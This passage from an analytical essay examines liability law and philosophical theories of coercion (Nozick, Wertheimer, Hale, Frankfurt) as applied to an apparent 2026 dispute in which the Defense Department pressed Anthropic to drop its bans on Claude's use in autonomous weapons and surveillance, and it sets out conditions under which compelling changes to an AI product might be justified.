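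A general warning that Claude is unreliable, like the one Amodei gave about autonomous weapons, might not satisfy the third condition. If Anthropic's engineers later discovered that the model tended to mistake ambulances for military trucks, the company would need to tell the department that too.

Some victims would have no claim even without Boyle. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a navy cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. The crew had decided to fire, and a court might rule differently if a model had made that decision. Courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors.

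The government is usually immune from lawsuits over combat, military design decisions and injuries abroad. If it forces a developer to remove a model's safeguards, civilians harmed by the model could therefore be left without compensation from either the developer or the government.

Outside the military, a developer's liability would depend on whether a law had left it any choice. In PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), two women developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic drug and sued its makers for inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court ruled against them because federal law did not let the makers strengthen the label on their own. A developer could make the same argument if Congress had barred its model from refusing certain requests, but not if it had agreed to remove the refusals in a contract it was free to turn down.

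A developer can also ask the government to cover its losses. A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets the Department of Defense promise this to contractors doing unusually hazardous work. The developer has to get the promise into its contract, and an order under the Defense Production Act would give it a defence against lawsuits but no right to reimbursement. A developer facing such an order would do well to ask for a written specification naming the exact filter or refusal the government wants removed.

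## When does pressure to change a product count as coercion?

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, while Anthropic's supporters thought the government was the one using force. To judge either claim, it helps to know what each side could fairly expect before the other made its demand, which philosophers call the baseline. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about coercion if they start from different baselines.

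### Nozick on threats and offers

Most modern accounts respond to "Coercion", an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions. Applied to this dispute, they mean that the Department of Defense coerced Anthropic into dropping its two bans only if:

1. the department wanted to stop Anthropic from keeping the bans
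2. it told Anthropic what would happen if the company kept them
3. those consequences made keeping the bans less attractive than dropping them
4. Anthropic believed the department
5. Anthropic dropped the bans
6. it did so partly to avoid the consequences.

Anthropic never dropped the bans, so by Nozick's definition the department tried to coerce the company and failed. The business partner that replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration was more plausibly coerced, if it acted out of fear of losing government business.

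Some philosophers deny that a threat must succeed to count as coercion, because its success may depend only on the victim's mood that day. The attempt also matters more than the result when we judge officials.

Nozick's harder problem was to separate threats from offers, which have the same structure. A robber will hurt you unless you hand over your wallet, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you pay. Nozick compared such proposals with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making a threat because people normally walk home unhurt, and he proposes to make his victim worse off than that. The travel agent is making an offer, since people don't normally get free holidays.

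But "expected" can refer to what will probably happen or to what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to skip one beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave predicts, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

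In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer who regularly sells to an addict refuses one day unless the addict beats somebody up. The addict expected to buy at the usual price, so the dealer is making a threat. If police had arrested the dealer and a stranger made the same proposal, it would be an offer, because the addict expected nothing from the stranger. A government agency that has bought from a developer for years and suddenly adds a condition is more like the regular dealer, while one that has never bought from the developer is more like the stranger.

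### Wertheimer's two questions

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in his 1987 book *Coercion*, which drew on American cases about contracts, plea bargains and blackmail, that a proposal is coercive only if it meets two conditions. It must threaten to put someone below a moral baseline, meaning worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. It must also leave her no reasonable choice except to give in.

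Whether someone has a reasonable alternative to giving in depends partly on the demand. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she could still reasonably refuse to commit murder. Oddly, this means that the worse the department's demand was, the harder it is to show that Anthropic had no reasonable alternative to accepting it. If the company was right that Claude would kill bystanders by mistake in an autonomous weapon, it had a good reason to refuse, even if that meant heavy losses.

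According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depended on what was at issue. A judge deciding whether to enforce a contract might therefore use a different baseline from a voter deciding whether a minister behaved badly.

### Hale and the power to refuse

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, thought that nearly all bargaining involves coercion. In one of his examples, the law forbids a hungry passer-by to eat a five-cent bag of peanuts without the owner's consent, so the passer-by pays to have that prohibition lifted. Similarly, a worker without property takes a job because the law forbids him to eat other people's food or farm their land. He can put pressure on the employer by withholding his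 labour, so his wages depend on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to deal.

Hale considered several ways of excluding ordinary bargaining from coercion and rejected them all. For example, if only wrongful pressure counts as coercion, condemning pressure for being coercive is circular. He preferred to use the word without moral judgement, and wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

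On Hale's view, Anthropic's usage policy is also coercive. The company can impose its terms partly because courts enforce contracts and protect software from copying, so its bans also rest on state power. If Congress gave officials control over those terms, Hale would say it had transferred the power to constrain people from one group to another, not necessarily increased the total.

An order to retrain Claude is harder to describe in this way. Hale thought that workers' power to withhold their labour was "neither created nor destroyed by the law". Anthropic's engineers could refuse to train a new model even if there were no law of property, so a government that ordered them to train one would be taking away a power it had never given them.

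*Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 essay on Hale's argument, objects that if it is coercive to keep other people away from what is yours, then a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Hale could accept this and add that the refusal is justified, but "coercion" would then cover so much that it would no longer help identify behaviour that needs an excuse. The essay also criticises the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive, for building the moral conclusion into the word.

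### Why the baseline decides most disputes

Suppose an agency has renewed a developer's contract three times and now says it will not renew again unless the developer drops a use restriction. The agency is making a threat if the baseline is what the developer expected, which was a fourth renewal, but an offer if the baseline is what the developer had a right to, because nobody has a right to another contract.

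The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a different comparison. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, summarises his objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is roughly how the recipient would fare without the person making the proposal. The developer would have no contract without the agency, so losing one would not make it worse off than this baseline.

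How the recipient came to be in a weak position also matters. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued in *Coercive Wage Offers* that some job offers are coercive for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with a destitute person on an island who is offered work for barely enough to live on. If the employer has stopped her from building a boat to reach the mainland, Zimmerman would compare the job with what she could have had there.

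Zimmerman's argument bears on the draft contract that Michael and Amodei were discussing on 4 March, the day after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Signing might have looked attractive to a company that was losing customers, but Zimmerman would compare the draft with Anthropic's position before the government scared those customers away.

The US Supreme Court has considered how much a state could lose and how far it has come to rely on the money when Congress puts conditions on funding for the states. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poor people, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". A state could lose more than 10% of its budget, and it had built up its existing programme over decades. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Court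 had upheld a condition that put less than half of 1% of the state's budget at risk.

Companies can't simply rely on those rulings, which protect states that have constitutional powers of their own. But comparing a company's position with the states' is a useful way to measure the pressure on it. The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue. A start-up that earned most of its income from the department would be closer to the states' position in 2012.

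### Five kinds of pressure

The table assumes that the government uses each act to make a developer drop a restriction. The answers for Wertheimer assume a company about as rich as Anthropic.

| Act | Nozick | Wertheimer | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing a contract | A threat only if the developer expected renewal | Not coercive | Coercive, usually mildly |
| Offering a contract only with an "any lawful use" clause | An offer | Not coercive | Coercive, usually mildly |
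| Barring the developer from defence systems | A threat | Probably not, since the company can bear the loss | Coercive |
| Telling contractors to drop all dealings with it | A threat | Coercive towards contractors, and probably towards the developer | Coercive, severely |
| Ordering production under penalty | A threat | Only if the order wrongs the developer | Coercive, severely |

Nozick and Wertheimer would not call non-renewal by itself coercive, because a customer who leaves without asking for anything isn't making a proposal. They can disagree when officials say they will leave unless the developer changes its terms, because Nozick would look at what the developer expected and Wertheimer at what it was owed. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement had a fixed two-year term, so the company had little reason to count on a renewal. Hale would still call non-renewal coercive, because the department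 would be using its money to get what it wants.

He is also the only one of the three who would find coercion in the offer of a new contract with an "any lawful use" clause. A developer that turns down the contract is no worse off than before, and it had no right to the sale. But Nozick and Wertheimer would both find a threat if officials said they would stop paying for work already under contract unless the developer accepted the clause.

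Barring a company from defence systems also takes away the sales it would have made through other contractors. Losing those sales makes Anthropic worse off than it expected to be, so Nozick would call the bar a threat. Wertheimer would first have to decide whether the bar was wrongful, and the judges disagreed about whether it was lawful. But even a wrongful bar would not coerce a company that could reasonably accept it and sell elsewhere, as Anthropic did. A small company that sold only to defence contractors might have no such alternative, so the same bar could coerce it.

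Hegseth ordered military contractors to drop all dealings with Anthropic. Under Wertheimer's test, a threat is coercive if it is wrongful and leaves its target no reasonable alternative to complying. Contractors had a right to choose the software for their civilian work, and it would have been unreasonable for them to risk a large military contract to keep a chatbot subscription. By this test, Hegseth coerced the contractors that obeyed.

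It is less clear whether Anthropic itself was coerced, because it held out, although a threat can be coercive even if the target refuses, as when someone won't hand their money to a robber. Taken literally, Hegseth's order also covered Amazon and Google, which supplied computing power to Anthropic and cloud services to the department. A company can survive losing some customers much more easily than losing its computing power, so Anthropic would probably have had no reasonable alternative if Hegseth had fully enforced the order.

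Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts disagree most oddly about an order under the Defense Production Act, since a refusal could lead to prison. Before the order, Anthropic could decline the work without being punished, so Nozick would see a threat. But if the order were lawful and just, Anthropic would have a duty to obey, and punishment for disobeying would not leave it worse off than it ought to be. The order would then not be coercive by Wertheimer's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts like Wertheimer's have trouble explaining justified coercion, such as ordinary law enforcement. Nozick's account is a more natural description of what a government does to a company, though Wertheimer's is more useful for deciding whether the company has a complaint.

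These disagreements might be a reason to stop using the word "coercion." In *How to Do Away With Coercion in the Law*, the law professor R. George Wright argues that the law has no reasonably definite idea of coercion and doesn't need one. The Anthropic litigation supports him to some extent, because judges can decide whether the department punished speech or exceeded a statute without a general theory of coercion. The word is harder to avoid in the public argument, where both sides used the idea to accuse each other.

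### Did Anthropic strong-arm the military?

Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to force the department to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth, as quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Hale would agree that Anthropic used coercion, since it withheld permission that the department wanted. But he would also call it coercion when the department withheld its business, so his agreement would not support an accusation against Anthropic.

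The accusation of coercion succeeds only if Anthropic proposed to make the department worse off than some fair baseline. The department had used Claude under both bans from the beginning. Anthropic proposed to continue on those terms or help it switch to another supplier, so the department would have lost nothing it had before. The result is the same under the subtraction baseline, because without Anthropic the department would have had no Claude at all.

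The charge would be true if the department were entitled to every lawful use of any model it bought. Hegseth came close to claiming this when he wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. No contract gave it that right. He could appeal to a citizen's duty to help defend the country, and such a duty may exist, but a cabinet secretary can't decide what it requires just by saying what he needs. Congress would have to decide that, as it does when it introduces conscription.

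The department's reliance on Claude makes its case stronger. The philosopher Joan McGregor explains coercion in terms of bargaining power rather than baselines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one that depends on it if the stronger party has influence over some serious harm and exploits its position. In February 2026 the department had no ready replacement for Claude in classified work. If soldiers' safety depended on Claude, Anthropic had considerable power over the department.

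It is much harder to show that Anthropic exploited that power. The company gave up most of its restrictions and kept two that the department had already accepted. Trump also undercut the claim that the government depended on Anthropic when he wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it", since a seller has little power over a buyer that doesn't need its product. He may have been exaggerating, because he allowed six months for the phase-out.

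Anthropic's demand for a restriction could have counted as coercion if the army had already come to rely on Claude without one. Suppose Anthropic had let the army use Claude in autonomous drones for two years, waited until the army depended on the drones, and then refused to supply the next model unless the army accepted a ban on that use. Like the addict's regular dealer, Anthropic would have been threatening to take away something its customer had good reason to expect.

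Active military operations can also change the moral baseline. Suppose a man is drowning, and the only boatman nearby demands $10,000 to save him. If the boatman has a duty to rescue him, the boatman is threatening to leave him worse off than he ought to be. A developer would be in a similar position if a missile were heading for a crowded base, only the developer's model could guide the interceptor, and the developer withheld permission to use it until the department gave in on something else.

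Michael's account of the 4 December meeting comes closest to this, because calling Anthropic for an exception could have delayed an operation. But there is no sign that Anthropic planned to ask for anything in return. It also couldn't switch off a deployed model, so in an emergency a commander could have used Claude first and argued about the contract later.

Judge Lin thought "strong-arm" referred to Anthropic's public statements. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion", and in that broad sense a critical interview can coerce an official. Recent philosophers mostly use the word more narrowly and exclude mere disapproval. American law protects public criticism that pressures people. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a case about a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, the Supreme Court held that speech doesn't lose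 protection merely because it may embarrass people or "coerce them into action".

### Threats passed through other companies

American judges have a separate test for officials who use informal threats to suppress speech. It comes from Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent the distributor Max Silverstein & Sons notices listing books it considered objectionable for young people. In the notices, the commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the company had done. Silverstein stopped selling the books.

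The commission couldn't prosecute anyone or ban a book, and it claimed only to give advice. The Supreme Court ruled against it 8–1. Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The publishers could sue even though the commission had sent its notices to their distributor.

In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, a financial regulator who supervised insurance companies in New York. She was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, offered its members. According to the association, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing the company's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An appeals court later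 ruled that she did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Under Vullo, judges ask whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Officials may still criticise a company harshly and try to persuade others to stop doing business with it.

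Philosophers mostly ask what a threat does to the person who receives it, but in Vullo the official's purpose also mattered. A threat to ruin a developer unless it lowered its prices would be coercive by most philosophers' standards, but it would not violate the rule in Vullo because it has nothing to do with speech. Judges also don't require the threat to succeed, whereas Nozick does.

The legal test also covers some threats to do otherwise lawful things. Vullo, for example, was entitled to pursue insurance violations. Some philosophers, including Mitchell Berman, think that whether a threat is wrong depends on whether it would be wrong to carry it out. This view works well for robbery but less well for blackmail, since a blackmailer may threaten to reveal something he has every right to reveal. The association accused Vullo of something closer to blackmail, offering to ignore violations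 in return for help against a political opponent.

Hegseth's post easily meets most of the Vullo test. He ran a department with enormous power over contractors, named a specific consequence, and alarmed many of Anthropic's customers. The lack of a statute allowing the ban wouldn't be a defense, since the Rhode Island commission had no power to enforce its wishes either. The remaining issue is his purpose. If he was punishing Anthropic's criticism, as Lin found, the post fits the rule well. If he was punishing only its refusal of a contract term, the post was still coercive, but the First Amendment would offer Anthropic much less protection.

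The test could matter more in less public disputes. Suppose a White House official calls a developer to complain that its chatbot is too critical of the President, and then mentions that the government is reviewing the company's merger. If courts treat the chatbot's answers as the developer's speech, the call looks like the coercion in Vullo. If the official instead asks the developer to delete a ban on surveillance from its usage policy, the developer would first have to convince a judge that the clause is speech and not just a business rule.

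### When would compulsion be justified?

Governments coerce people all the time, and most people think some coercion is justified. People who refuse to pay taxes can lose their property, and in many countries those who refuse conscription can go to prison. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought the state could use coercion to stop people from violating one another's rights, because doing so removed an obstacle to freedom. His argument justifies laws against robbery, but it gives less support for coercing Anthropic, whose refusal to sell more permissions didn't clearly violate anyone's rights.

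Conscription is a better comparison. Its defenders argue that everyone benefits from national defence and that some people must carry more of the burden than others when there aren't enough volunteers. A government could make the same argument for compelling an AI developer, and it would be much more convincing under five conditions.

Any power to compel changes to an AI product should rest on clear legislation. Congress authorises taxes and conscription after public debate, and the rules cover whole classes of people. An AI law could likewise specify when an official may override a use restriction, and whether the official may also order changes to filters or training. This would be fairer than using a disputed reading of the Defense Production Act of 1950 against a company that has just criticised the official.

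A government should also need a real emergency before it orders a company to supply a product for a use that its makers think is wrong. Such an order is more intrusive than a tax, which takes only money and doesn't require an emergency. It should be used only to prevent a serious harm that ordinary purchasing can't prevent in time, and it should end when the emergency does.

Necessity is harder to prove than urgency. The government should show that no other supplier can do the job, and it should demand the smallest change that would work. If deleting a clause is enough, it shouldn't order a developer to retrain its model. The department might answer that a replacement exists but is less accurate, and that more people would die as a result. That could be a good argument, but the department should support it with test results that outsiders can check.

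Compensation would not make an unjust order just, but it would stop the public from making one company pay for the public's defence. The developer should receive a fair price and protection from lawsuits over the changes it was ordered to make. The makers of Agent Orange had to pay their own settlement costs, which is a good reason to write that protection into the law or the order.

Finally, an independent judge should review the order. In an emergency, the review could happen within days of the order taking effect, with secret evidence if necessary. The judge should know what the government intends to do with the model, such as using Claude against a particular attack, because a judge can't properly assess every lawful use that anyone might think of later.

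Meeting all five conditions would still not justify making a company help with something seriously wrong. Many countries that conscript soldiers let conscientious objectors do other work. A developer could similarly help the government move to a different model instead of supplying its own. But in Gillette v. United States (1971), the Supreme Court held that American draft law exempted only people who opposed all war, not those who opposed a particular war. Anthropic was willing to help the military with nearly everything and objected to only two uses, so it more closely resembles the objectors who were not exempt.

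Suppose hackers have shut down the computers of hundreds of hospitals, and only one model can find the flaw they used. The model's cybersecurity filter blocks the work, and the developer refuses to lift it. Congress has passed a law for such cases. A judge approves an order that lifts the filter for one government team for 30 days, and the government pays the developer and covers its legal risks. The order would still be coercive by Nozick's account, but the case for it would be strong. Hegseth's demand, by contrast, had no end date and applied to every lawful use, and he told Anthropic at the time that he had many other vendors.
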